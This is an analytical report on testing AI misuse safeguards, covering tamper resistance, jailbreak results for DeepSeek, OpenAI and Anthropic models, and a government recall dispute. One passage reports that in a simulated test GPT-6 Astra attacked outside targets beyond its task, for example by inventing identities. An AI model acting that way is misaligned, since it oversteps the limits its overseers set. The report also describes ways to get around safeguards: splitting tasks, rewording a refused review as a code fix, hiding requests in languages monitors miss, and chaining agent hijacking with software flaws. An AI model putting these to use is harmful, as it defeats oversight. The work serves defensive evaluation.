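| Filtered, preprocessed to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, preprocessed to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Preprocessing eliminated the filtered model's disadvantage on the retraining questions and more than half of it on new ones. It also made an unfiltered model look as resistant as a filtered one. These results are averages of only three runs, which varied considerably, but they show that slow retraining doesn't prove that knowledge is missing. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues also prove mathematically that removing information can't by itself guarantee slow recovery. The filtered models do know less when they are released, but the conclusion that the missing knowledge is hard to restore hasn't held up.

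Filtering gave a similar result in models that work with proteins instead of text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tested models with up to three billion parameters after viral proteins were removed from their training data. Retraining on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost ability, though larger models needed more computation.

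Defences that try to make refusals permanent have done worse. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways, including five models with published defences. They scored harmful answers from 0 to 1 and counted only attacks that lowered the model's performance on a general test by no more than 10%. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. The TAR defence lowered the worst score by 0.12, but before any attack, the model scored only 0.18 on the general test with TAR, compared with about 0.45 without it. Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences themselves, and none withstood full-strength attacks. Some helped against a much weaker attack, so they may still protect against accidental damage.

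Some attackers may not need to retrain the model. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tried simpler attacks on two defences against retraining, and attack success rates rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

Two newer methods have better results. One is SpecDef, by Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, which rearranges some of a model's parameters so that its answers stay the same but ordinary retraining ruins the model. It takes seconds to apply, and at high enough settings it stopped every ordinary retraining method they tried. But they also proved that an attacker who understands the defence can undo it by making the model larger, and that the resources needed grow only in proportion to the added size. The proof covers a broad class of defences that work by slowing down retraining. SpecDef may therefore stop careless or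 unskilled users, but not the adaptive attackers who matter most.

The other method intervenes during the original training. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data, then used some of them to train the model to be worse at medicine. Medicine was a harmless substitute for weapons knowledge. At about one billion parameters, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to bring the model up to an unfiltered model's level at medicine, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The advantage over filtering alone grew with model size, from three times at the smallest to 20 times at the largest.

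But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text used to train that model. The method also made the models somewhat worse at biology, the nearest subject that Glarou and Jaggi wanted to preserve. Nobody has yet published an independent retest, and the largest model tested was far smaller than the open-weight models people use. No method has yet shown strong tamper resistance that survived independent testing, though the trend with size is encouraging.

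### DeepSeek-V4-Pro

Attackers can also get around safeguards by writing a better prompt, without changing the model's parameters. In May 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model much more capable than those in the tamper-resistance experiments. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model refused every direct request for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, but that jailbreaks succeeded between 98% and 100% of the time in every domain.

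The three jailbreaks took an estimated 15, 45 and 150 minutes of an attacker's time. Somebody had posted the quickest one on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked unchanged with a 100% success rate. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

Struppek and colleagues ran the tests through DeepSeek's own online service, the only place where the company could still add a filter to block the published jailbreak. The tests didn't measure uplift, but they show that a model can score perfectly on direct requests and still have almost no resistance to manipulation.

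OpenAI's worst-case test would have been more informative for a model like this. However, *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report comparing open-weight AI practices in several countries, found large differences in safety work and no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how to release an advanced model openly.

### Whether to release

The main argument against releasing the weights of a highly capable model is that the release cannot be undone. An error in the safety tests therefore does more harm than it would for a model the company could withdraw, so the evidence of safety should be stronger.

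Openness also has large benefits. NTIA lists wider participation in research, less market concentration, and privacy for users who don't want to share their data. Safety research benefits too, because outsiders could retest *Deep Ignorance* only after O'Brien and colleagues released the models. Hugging Face's security team needed an open-weight model to investigate an intrusion after commercial services refused. Some users object to refusals themselves, and one told the public radio station WNYC that they create "a stifling intellectual climate".

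Supporters of open release often judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning the harm its release would add to what people can already do with search engines, textbooks and existing models. This risk also depends on society's other defences. In an interview with Tech Brew (2024), the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani applied this reasoning to voice-cloning scams, asking how far existing defences already dealt with the new risk. Supporters argue that if people can already use a freely available model to do the same harm, withholding another one loses its benefits and prevents very little.

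This argument is sound for a single release, and OpenAI's second question about gpt-oss is a version of it, but it runs into difficulty with a series of releases. If each new model scored three points higher on a test of dangerous biology than the best open model before it, each developer could correctly call its own contribution small, but after ten releases the best open model would be 30 points better. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering absolute risk as well, which is why OpenAI's first question matters. The argument also gives careless developers too much influence. Attackers can turn to the least protected capable model, a problem behind FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), and each poorly protected release makes the next one look less harmful by comparison.

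The think tank CFG recommends a tiered approach, in which the risks at each level of capability determine whether a developer can release a model and with which additional safeguards. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that governments could use hosting platforms and cloud companies to enforce a ban on models that fail safety assessments. This would make dangerous models harder for ordinary users to find, but it wouldn't delete existing copies. The article accepts that the ban would be hard to enforce against foreign companies and data centres without international cooperation.

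If a model stays well below OpenAI's High level even after serious attempts to make it dangerous, I think the benefits of openness outweigh the risk. For a model above that level, the developer would have to rely on tamper resistance, and the retests give little reason to trust it. Delaying release may still help. According to WNYC, open models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, and security researchers think companies that use closed models to find and fix software flaws may keep an advantage over attackers with open ones. A delay is less useful against biological weapons, because vaccines and disease surveillance take much longer to develop than a software patch.

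## OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra: government testers with inside access

A company that runs its model on its own servers can invite outsiders to attack the safeguards before release, then fix the weaknesses they find. In 2025 OpenAI did this with two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Under voluntary agreements, they tested GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, which uses websites and a computer on the user's behalf.

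### What the testers received in 2025

AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, two months before the company released ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what the institute had to work with:

- prototypes of safeguards that the company had not made public
- "helpful-only" versions of the models, without some of the usual guardrails
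- OpenAI's internal policy on what counts as biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for misuse
- the option of having particular safeguards switched off, including the system that bans accounts

This access spares testers work that an outside attacker has to do by guesswork. When an outsider's request fails, they often can't tell whether the model refused it or a monitor blocked it. A tester who can read the monitor's reasoning can see which part of the request triggered the block and change it. With a helpful-only model, the tester can attack the monitor without first getting past the model's refusals. With bans switched off, the tester can keep trying after hundreds of failures.

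If testers with these advantages find nothing, that is much better evidence of resistance than an outsider finding nothing. But a criminal might not have found the jailbreaks these testers find, and OpenAI made this point about some of AISI's discoveries.

AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and the two teams met about once a week. AISI found universal jailbreaks against the monitors, some by hand and some with automated attacks, and OpenAI used them to improve the monitors and measure the improvement. AISI also found faults in OpenAI's product configuration that let harmful material pass in or out without triggering moderation, and that testing a classifier on its own would not reveal.

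By the end of the work, AISI could still find universal jailbreaks that evaded the whole system. These required sophisticated techniques, and developing them triggered many moderation flags. OpenAI concludes that it would probably detect a real attacker through usage monitoring and eventually ban them. That is plausible for an attacker using one account, but less certain for one who spreads the attempts over many accounts or develops most of the attack on a different model.

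CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped it understand the system's architecture, and later attacked the released product. It found two software vulnerabilities that at first seemed useless because of other protections. The team then combined them with agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection, in an attack that worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker remotely control the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on any website where the user had logged in.

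OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of the report. The software and the model might each have passed separate tests, since the software flaws were harmless without the hijacking. Tests of a layered defence must therefore include attacks that combine weaknesses in different layers. However, ChatGPT Agent was already on the market when the CAISI team found the flaws.

### Five principles for evaluating safeguards

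AISI had set out its general approach in February 2025 in *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, which comes with a template of questions for developers. The five principles are steps to take in order:

1. **State the requirements.** The developer writes down what the safeguards must prevent, ideally naming the attackers it has in mind.
2. **Set out a plan.** It lists the safeguards of three kinds. System safeguards stop people who can use the model from getting harmful behaviour out of it, access safeguards keep dangerous people from using it at all, and maintenance safeguards keep the others effective over time.
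3. **Document the evidence.** This can include red teaming of the whole system or its parts, tests on fixed datasets and automated attacks. Third parties should gather some of the evidence or review what the developer has gathered.
4. **Plan regular reassessments.** The developer also improves its testing as best practices develop.
5. **Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.** The developer writes a justification, shows it to relevant third parties for criticism and, where possible, publishes a redacted version.

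The five steps include no minimum standard, so a developer could follow them all and still set an undemanding requirement in the first or accept thin evidence in the last. If anything prevents this, it is the involvement of third parties, but the AI Security Institute lets developers decide how much to show them.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

The institute prefers to measure progress by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. The clearest improvement in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, is the one Davies described in his talk, from about 10 minutes to more than seven hours. According to the report, the longer attack required a new technique, which AISI expects a novice would have taken far longer to develop.

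Both figures are for biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. Protection can be much weaker on other subjects, as Davies's comparison of five hours with 10 minutes on one model shows. He also found large differences between companies, with some of the latest models taking about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours. AISI also found malicious requests that some systems answered without any jailbreak. A figure for "OpenAI's safeguards" or "Anthropic's safeguards" therefore means little without the model and subject it applies to.

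AISI found only a weak relationship between a model's general capability and its resistance to attack, although smarter models might be expected to be harder to trick because they better understand what the user is trying to do. The data came from a public competition that AISI had run with the security company Gray Swan, in which people attacked many models. AISI compared each model's resistance with its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. The R² was 0.097, meaning that differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the differences in resistance. This fits Davies's view that targeted investment matters more than general capability.

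A more capable model can be easier to attack if its safeguards don't keep up. An attacker might hold a conversation in a language or code that the model understands but a weaker monitoring model doesn't. This is a practical version of the problem behind the impossibility theorem for fast filters, and it doesn't require time-lock puzzles. Testers therefore can't assume that a good result for one model will hold for its successor.

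AISI doesn't expect safeguards to stop all misuse, because the cost of building a model with any given capability falls quickly and some of those models will have weak protection. It argues that strong safeguards on the leading models provide time between when defenders learn of a dangerous capability and when it becomes cheap and widely available. In that time, people can use the capability defensively and governments can prepare. By this standard, a safeguard that takes seven hours to jailbreak has still failed to stop that attacker, but it may have stopped many people who would have spent only ten minutes trying.

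### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

The next published results concerned the cyberattack safeguards in GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the model went through the company's full suite of safety tests before release, including targeted red teaming in cybersecurity and biology. AISI tested the cyber safeguards and found a universal jailbreak in six hours. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied for the test. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* adds that it worked in long exchanges where the model acted as an agent.

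Six hours is much longer than the 10 minutes it had taken in 2025 to get past a model's safeguards on less protected subjects, so OpenAI had probably extended serious protection beyond biology. The comparison is rough, since the models and the requests were different. More importantly, OpenAI updated its safeguards several times in response, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked, so outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's claim that it was better than the version that had failed.

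For GPT-5.6, released in the summer of 2026, OpenAI ran automated searches for universal jailbreaks that used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an older Nvidia graphics processor. *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, by the security company Penligent, reports from OpenAI's system card that AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. The jailbroken model apparently kept its performance on public hacking benchmarks. OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and blocked them.

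Repairing each reported jailbreak is useful, but it doesn't show how many are left. If testers find a new one in every round, they would probably find another in the next. Several rounds in a row in which testers found nothing, or took much longer each time to find a jailbreak, would be better evidence that the safeguards had become hard to break.

### GPT-6 Astra and the "Critical" rating

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. It is the first model the company has rated "Critical" in cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own rules for tracking dangerous capabilities and deciding what safeguards they require. A model is Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only the goal.

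The rating relies mainly on OpenAI's own experiments. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an experiment in which experts supervised the model for safety but gave it no ideas. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and built a working attack in 29 hours. The experts then realised that their copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

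The security firm Irregular also found a sharp increase, though a less complete one. On its tests with real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* shows that most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, as did all of those in the hardest group. OpenAI reports that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. A company eager to release its product could have used these results to argue for a lower rating, so the Critical rating is a point in OpenAI's favour.

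The rating also delayed Astra. OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks after agents running one of its cyber evaluations broke into a third party's systems. This was the intrusion that Hugging Face's staff had to investigate with an open-weight model. Astra wasn't involved, but according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then held back parts of its development and release for several weeks while strengthening and testing the safeguards.

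The resulting system has several layers. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful cyber requests even when an attacker disguises them. Fast classifiers, some of which read the model's activations, flag conversations about dangerous subjects for a slower model that reasons about whether to block the answer. For some higher-risk uses, the system can pause the text on the user's screen while it checks. Other monitors look for harmful actions the model takes on its own initiative. OpenAI can also restrict or ban accounts that repeatedly cause concern.

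### Different limits for different users

Astra's refusals depend partly on who is asking. If OpenAI assesses an account as higher risk, it can switch the model to a stricter setting that refuses most of the dual-use cyber requests it would normally accept. The monitors also take in more context for these users, because someone can split an attack into requests that each look acceptable. Verified defenders can apply for Daybreak Blue access, which has looser limits for authorised security work.

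In OpenAI's tests, Astra built a proof-of-concept exploit, a working demonstration that a software flaw is dangerous, 2.4% of the time with standard access and 92% of the time with Daybreak Blue. Its completion rate on red-teaming tasks rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Some limits remain with Daybreak Blue, and Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the arbitrary cyber requests in a separate test.

Vetting users is a sensible answer to the dual-use problem because it supplies context that a text filter lacks. It also makes vetted accounts worth stealing, since a thief gets what an ordinary user would need a good jailbreak to obtain. OpenAI requires individual members to turn on extra account security and includes compromised trusted users among the threats it plans for. It doesn't publish a test of how hard it is for an impostor to pass the vetting.

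At launch, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work, so defenders outside that group had to wait for wider access. OpenAI said it expected the safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately wanted, and warned that they might interrupt work with no obvious connection to security.

### What 91.5% measures

Two days before the release, OpenAI announced that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". The most prominent number in support was that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card gives results for other subjects as well:

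| Subject of the jailbreak prompts | Refused by GPT-5.6 Sol | Refused by GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cyber | 59.0% | 91.5% |

Astra improved in every row, by much more than chance could explain. But its lowest score is in cyber, the only subject where OpenAI considers the model's abilities Critical. The 95% confidence interval for that score runs from 88.4% to 94.4%.

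OpenAI chose the test set. The prompts were written by attacker models, including an automated red-teaming system called GPT-Red, that were instructed to get past GPT models. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier models' low scores are unsurprising because the prompts were designed to beat them. GPT-5.6 Sol's 59% is therefore a poor guide to how it would do on new attacks, and the 32.5-point gap probably overstates the improvement.

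OpenAI also trains Astra against automated attackers, so the model might have simply learned their style. To check for this, the company took half the prompts from an attacker that it had not used to produce training data. This is good practice, but publishing separate scores for the two halves would have been more informative, because a single score could hide a much lower result on the unfamiliar half.

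OpenAI ran this test on the model alone, with the classifiers and other production safeguards switched off, so some of the 8.5% of jailbreak prompts that succeeded would presumably fail against the full product. But the prompts were fixed in advance, and a determined attacker who adapts them could succeed more than 8.5% of the time.

The risk depends heavily on what the successful prompts had in common, which the average doesn't show. The width of the confidence interval suggests a set of a few hundred prompts, so perhaps 30 of them got through. If these were 30 unrelated tricks that each worked on one request, an attacker would need a new one for every step of a project. If most of them used the same trick, an attacker could keep reusing it to get past Astra's own refusals, and only the other layers of protection could stop them.

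OpenAI also ran a harder test, in which attackers could converse with the model and change their approach in response to its answers. The model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of a given number of attempts. This test comes much closer to measuring what a persistent attacker could do, and its attackers were quite different from those used in training. Astra again did better than earlier models. The conversational test deserves more weight than the 91.5% that OpenAI made its headline figure.

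### What outsiders checked

Four private red-teaming organisations attacked Astra's complete set of safeguards before release. Unlike ordinary users, they could see which layer had blocked a request. OpenAI reports that the testers found no jailbreak that met its severity criteria. To qualify, a jailbreak had to obtain help that the policies forbid while leaving the model capable enough to be useful. For cyber, OpenAI measured this on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits from known flaws.

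This testing is the strongest outside evidence for OpenAI's conclusion, since it covers the full system and involves people who adapt. Its weight depends on how hard the testers tried, and OpenAI published neither the organisations' names nor the hours they worked. A month of work by each of the four teams would be impressive, but two days each would have established little, given that AISI needed six hours for GPT-5.5.

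OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. The company added protections against them and continued testing. Its searchers could read Astra's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, so these jailbreaks would have been harder for an outsider to find. The company accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model like this, and aims to make them hard to find.

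Astra looked less secure in an outside organisation's test than in OpenAI's own. SecureBio, the non-profit that had tested gpt-oss, checked the biological safeguards with requests it had selected itself. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It gave a safe response 99.8% of the time on OpenAI's questions about severe biological risks. Part of this gap must come from different views of what is dangerous, and SecureBio has noted that the answers it counts as failures vary in how risky they are. Astra also refused more harmless requests in SecureBio's test than its predecessor did, 4.7% compared with 1%.

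Prompt injection results show a similar difference. In OpenAI's internal test, Astra resisted 99.79% of instructions planted in outside material. Gray Swan tested it with 1,810 attacks selected from its public competitions and estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed, down from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan's estimate is more relevant to a user deciding whether to give an agent access to a bank account, because it accounts for repeated attempts with attacks that people had already found effective.

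Astra's system card includes no government test of the model's safeguards against misuse, such as the jailbreak tests on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. AISI examined whether Astra would misbehave on its own and how easily people could monitor its reasoning. The institute may also have tested the safeguards without publishing the results. The public therefore can't tell whether the team that broke the two previous models within hours would have needed longer for Astra.

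OpenAI did well on the first two of AISI's five principles. It stated what the safeguards must prevent, named scenarios such as an attack on the international financial system, and described the layers of safeguards in detail. It also has a plan for continued testing, with a team on call around the clock for new jailbreaks. It was weaker on the last step, deciding whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI's leadership decided that they were, based on an internal Safeguards Report and a recommendation from the company's Safety Advisory Group. The public version is a summary that leaves out details that could help attackers and doesn't say what level of remaining risk would have been too high.

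The published evidence supports the claim that Astra is considerably harder to misuse than GPT-5.6 Sol. The claim that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk is stronger. Astra is also much better at hacking, so each successful jailbreak could do more damage, and the total risk could stay the same or rise even with better safeguards. To show that the risk fell, OpenAI would have to publish estimates of how much effort it takes to jailbreak the full system and how much harm an attacker could then do.

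### Since the release

OpenAI's conclusion also covered harmful actions that the model takes without a malicious user, but an outside test has complicated that part. In its own experiment, OpenAI planted tempting targets outside the assigned task, and Astra never attacked them. AISI built a different simulation, with a difficult hacking exercise in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for example by inventing identities to get malicious code into somebody else's software project. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, Astra still attacked outside targets in two of 500 runs.

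Everything in the test was simulated, and Astra often considered that possibility in its reasoning, so it might behave better with real targets. But on September 28, 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that Astra misbehaved in the test more often than previous OpenAI models, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of it as the company's most aligned model. OpenAI had already added a warning to the system card on September 9 that an absence of failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

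The same caution applies to the jailbreak tests, for which less new evidence has appeared. The AI Security Institute's list of safeguards research up to November 23, 2026 includes no test of Astra's resistance to misuse.

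## Claude Fable 5: released, withdrawn and restored over a disputed jailbreak

OpenAI's leadership decided for itself that Astra's safeguards were sufficient. Three months earlier, Anthropic had made the same judgement about Claude Fable 5, and the US government overruled it three days after the release. Researchers at Amazon had got the model to do something its safeguards should have blocked. Anthropic acknowledged this, but argued that the task was harmless and that it had blocked such tasks only as a precaution.

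### The release and the evidence behind it

Anthropic had kept its Mythos models from the public because they were so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. From April 2026 it offered the first one only to selected organisations that protect important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. On June 9 it released the next model in two versions with the same parameters. Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, while the public got Claude Fable 5, with classifiers that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one.

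When a classifier flags a request in one of Anthropic's apps, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user sees a notice. A false positive therefore disrupts the user less than a refusal would. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's launch announcement, reported that fewer than 5% of sessions included such a switch. The cybersecurity classifiers work in two stages, like the January 2026 version of Constitutional Classifiers.

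The announcement's most prominent evidence was an external bug bounty that had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on both versions, defines a universal jailbreak as one that unblocks most or all cyber tasks at once. It also reports that participants spent those hours attacking a different model, Opus 4.8, protected by the same classifier and a similar probe. In about 100,000 attempts, they found two jailbreaks, each effective on a single task. A private bounty on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded.

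Participants had no API access, so they couldn't automate their attacks, and they couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked. Anthropic lists both limits as reasons for caution. Even without these limits, 1,000 hours with no success would be compatible with a true rate of about one universal jailbreak every 330 hours.

The AI Security Institute made faster progress, and within a few hours its testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but they couldn't reliably get it to complete a long one. They were still working on this when Anthropic released the model. The institute warned against comparing these times with its results on other models, because it had to adapt its methods to long agentic tasks.

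Other tests point to a large improvement over earlier models. Anthropic's automated attacker, which could split a task into pieces and retry after a block, completed 73% of a set of short cyber tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, got Opus 4.8 with Fable-style safeguards to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser, but needed five days to adapt its attack to the final version of the safeguards. Anthropic expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts. The evidence roughly fits that expectation, but AISI's progress in under three days suggests that the classifiers only narrowly met it.

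### The first public claim of a jailbreak

Shortly after the release, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have "liberated" Fable 5, and published screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that the hacker had overcome only the model's own refusals, and that the separate classifiers that guard against the worst risks had kept working. The company added that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained general information that was already public.

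Refusal training is also a safeguard, so Pliny had probably found a jailbreak by the usual definition. But Anthropic counted only bypasses that give meaningful help with the most dangerous activities. It relied on a similar distinction when Amazon's findings reached the White House later that week.

### Amazon's report and the export controls

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* gives the fullest outside description of the Amazon researchers' work. Anthropic had asked its author, Luta founder Katie Moussouris, to read the report. The researchers tested Fable 5 on open-source code with publicly known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues, but it fixed the code when they asked for that instead. The researchers then manually turned its output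 into scripts that tested the fixes.

A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the repairs to learn where the flaws are. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Amazon notified Anthropic of the finding. Herrera and Nolan report in *The week that changed AI* (2026) that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it on June 11 during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day, adding that he was concerned about the cyber abilities of all the leading models. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies called senior officials.

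Accounts of the next day conflict. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down without providing details of the threat. At 5:21 that evening, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring government approval before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

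US export rules treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality and switched off both models for everyone by about 10 p.m.

The United States had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model that the public was already using. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) quotes European politicians who saw the move as a warning about depending on American technology. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that UK hospitals, companies and researchers had been using the model.

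The order is weak evidence of how serious the jailbreak was, because the jailbreak may not have been the only reason for it. Earlier in the year, the administration had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to allow the military unrestricted lawful use of its models. Sacks denied any connection. But Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, after a dispute over which foreign organisations could use Mythos.

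### Four categories and a safety margin

After restoring the model in July, Anthropic published a detailed account of what its cyber classifiers should and shouldn't block. The account sorts requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, removing stolen data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised test attacks on a client's network, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
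| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, fixing simple or already known flaws | Allow, apart from some mistaken blocks |

Defenders regularly do some of the work in the prohibited category, such as testing whether an attacker could evade antivirus software. Anthropic still blocks this work because it judges that attackers would gain much more from it than defenders would.

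Anthropic calls the blocks on probably harmless requests a safety margin. To use made-up numbers, suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, and openly harmful ones score at least 60. If the developer blocks everything from 60 upwards, an attacker who disguises a harmful request so that it scores 55 will succeed. Blocking from 30 upwards stops that attacker, but also every harmless request that scores between 30 and 60. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model.

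The company grades jailbreaks by how far they get past this margin:

- A **minor** jailbreak gets the model to do something inside the margin, or sometimes something ambiguous, but none of the harmful tasks that the classifiers exist to stop.
- A **narrow harmful** jailbreak unblocks one specific harmful behaviour.
- A **universal** jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviours.

Anthropic graded every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by June 30 as minor, including Amazon's.

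### Whether a bypass inside the margin is a failure

Anthropic argued that the margin had worked, because an attacker had got past the point where the classifiers start blocking but had not reached anything dangerous. To support this, it gave the same problems to other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws as Fable 5. All eight models it tried, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. This comparison is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave an attacker nothing new.

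Anthropic's comparison is weaker evidence about the technique, because the researchers worked with known and planted flaws and Anthropic compared the models only on those. A request to fix code went to Fable 5 at full strength. If someone had submitted code containing a flaw that only a Mythos-level model could find, the repair might have revealed it, and Anthropic classes finding such flaws as high-risk. The classifiers might have caught such a request, but the comparison doesn't test that.

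Anthropic classes finding flaws as high-risk only when other models can't do it, but it makes no such exception for writing exploits, which it says it blocks. By that standard, the one output in Amazon's report that demonstrated an exploit was a failure of the safeguards, even if it did no harm. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on June 12, mentioned only "previously known, minor vulnerabilities", not the exploit.

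The government made its case mostly through social media posts and unnamed officials, and Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern. Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities. One told Axios that other companies' models didn't pose the same threat because none exceeded the level Mythos had set. That argument concerns what Fable 5 could do with its safeguards fully removed, which Anthropic's comparison did not address. A source familiar with the government's thinking also complained of a "lack of seriousness" and said the government would not have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

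Amazon didn't publicly support the controls. Its spokesperson said only that governments often ask cloud companies about security risks, and that Amazon doesn't share the details. Amazon didn't play a leading role in the later negotiations.

Most outside security experts who commented sided with Anthropic. Moussouris argued that finding, fixing and testing flaws is the most valuable thing a model can do for defenders, and that removing this ability would inevitably make the model worse at repairs. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, reports that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised the letter.

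Moussouris acknowledged that her fellow signatories hadn't read Amazon's report, so their letter is little evidence about that finding. They also wrote that Mythos-class models are "not uniquely good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks. That claim is fair for the kind of code review Amazon tested, but not for writing difficult exploits. In Anthropic's tests on known Firefox flaws, run without safeguards, Mythos 5 produced a working exploit in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8.

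The signatories also criticised Anthropic, writing that Fable 5's protections were so aggressive that security professionals had joked about them on launch day. Anthropic conceded that many users found the protections too broad. The same classifiers were thus accused of blocking both too much and too little. Both complaints can be right, because blocking one wording of a dual-use request inconveniences defenders without stopping an attacker who tries another.

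Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials wanted guardrails nobody could bypass, which no developer can currently provide. Nobody had reported a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 by the end of June, but Anthropic thought somebody would probably find one eventually. It also warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt new releases across the industry. A government that wants to act on jailbreaks therefore needs a way to decide which ones are serious.

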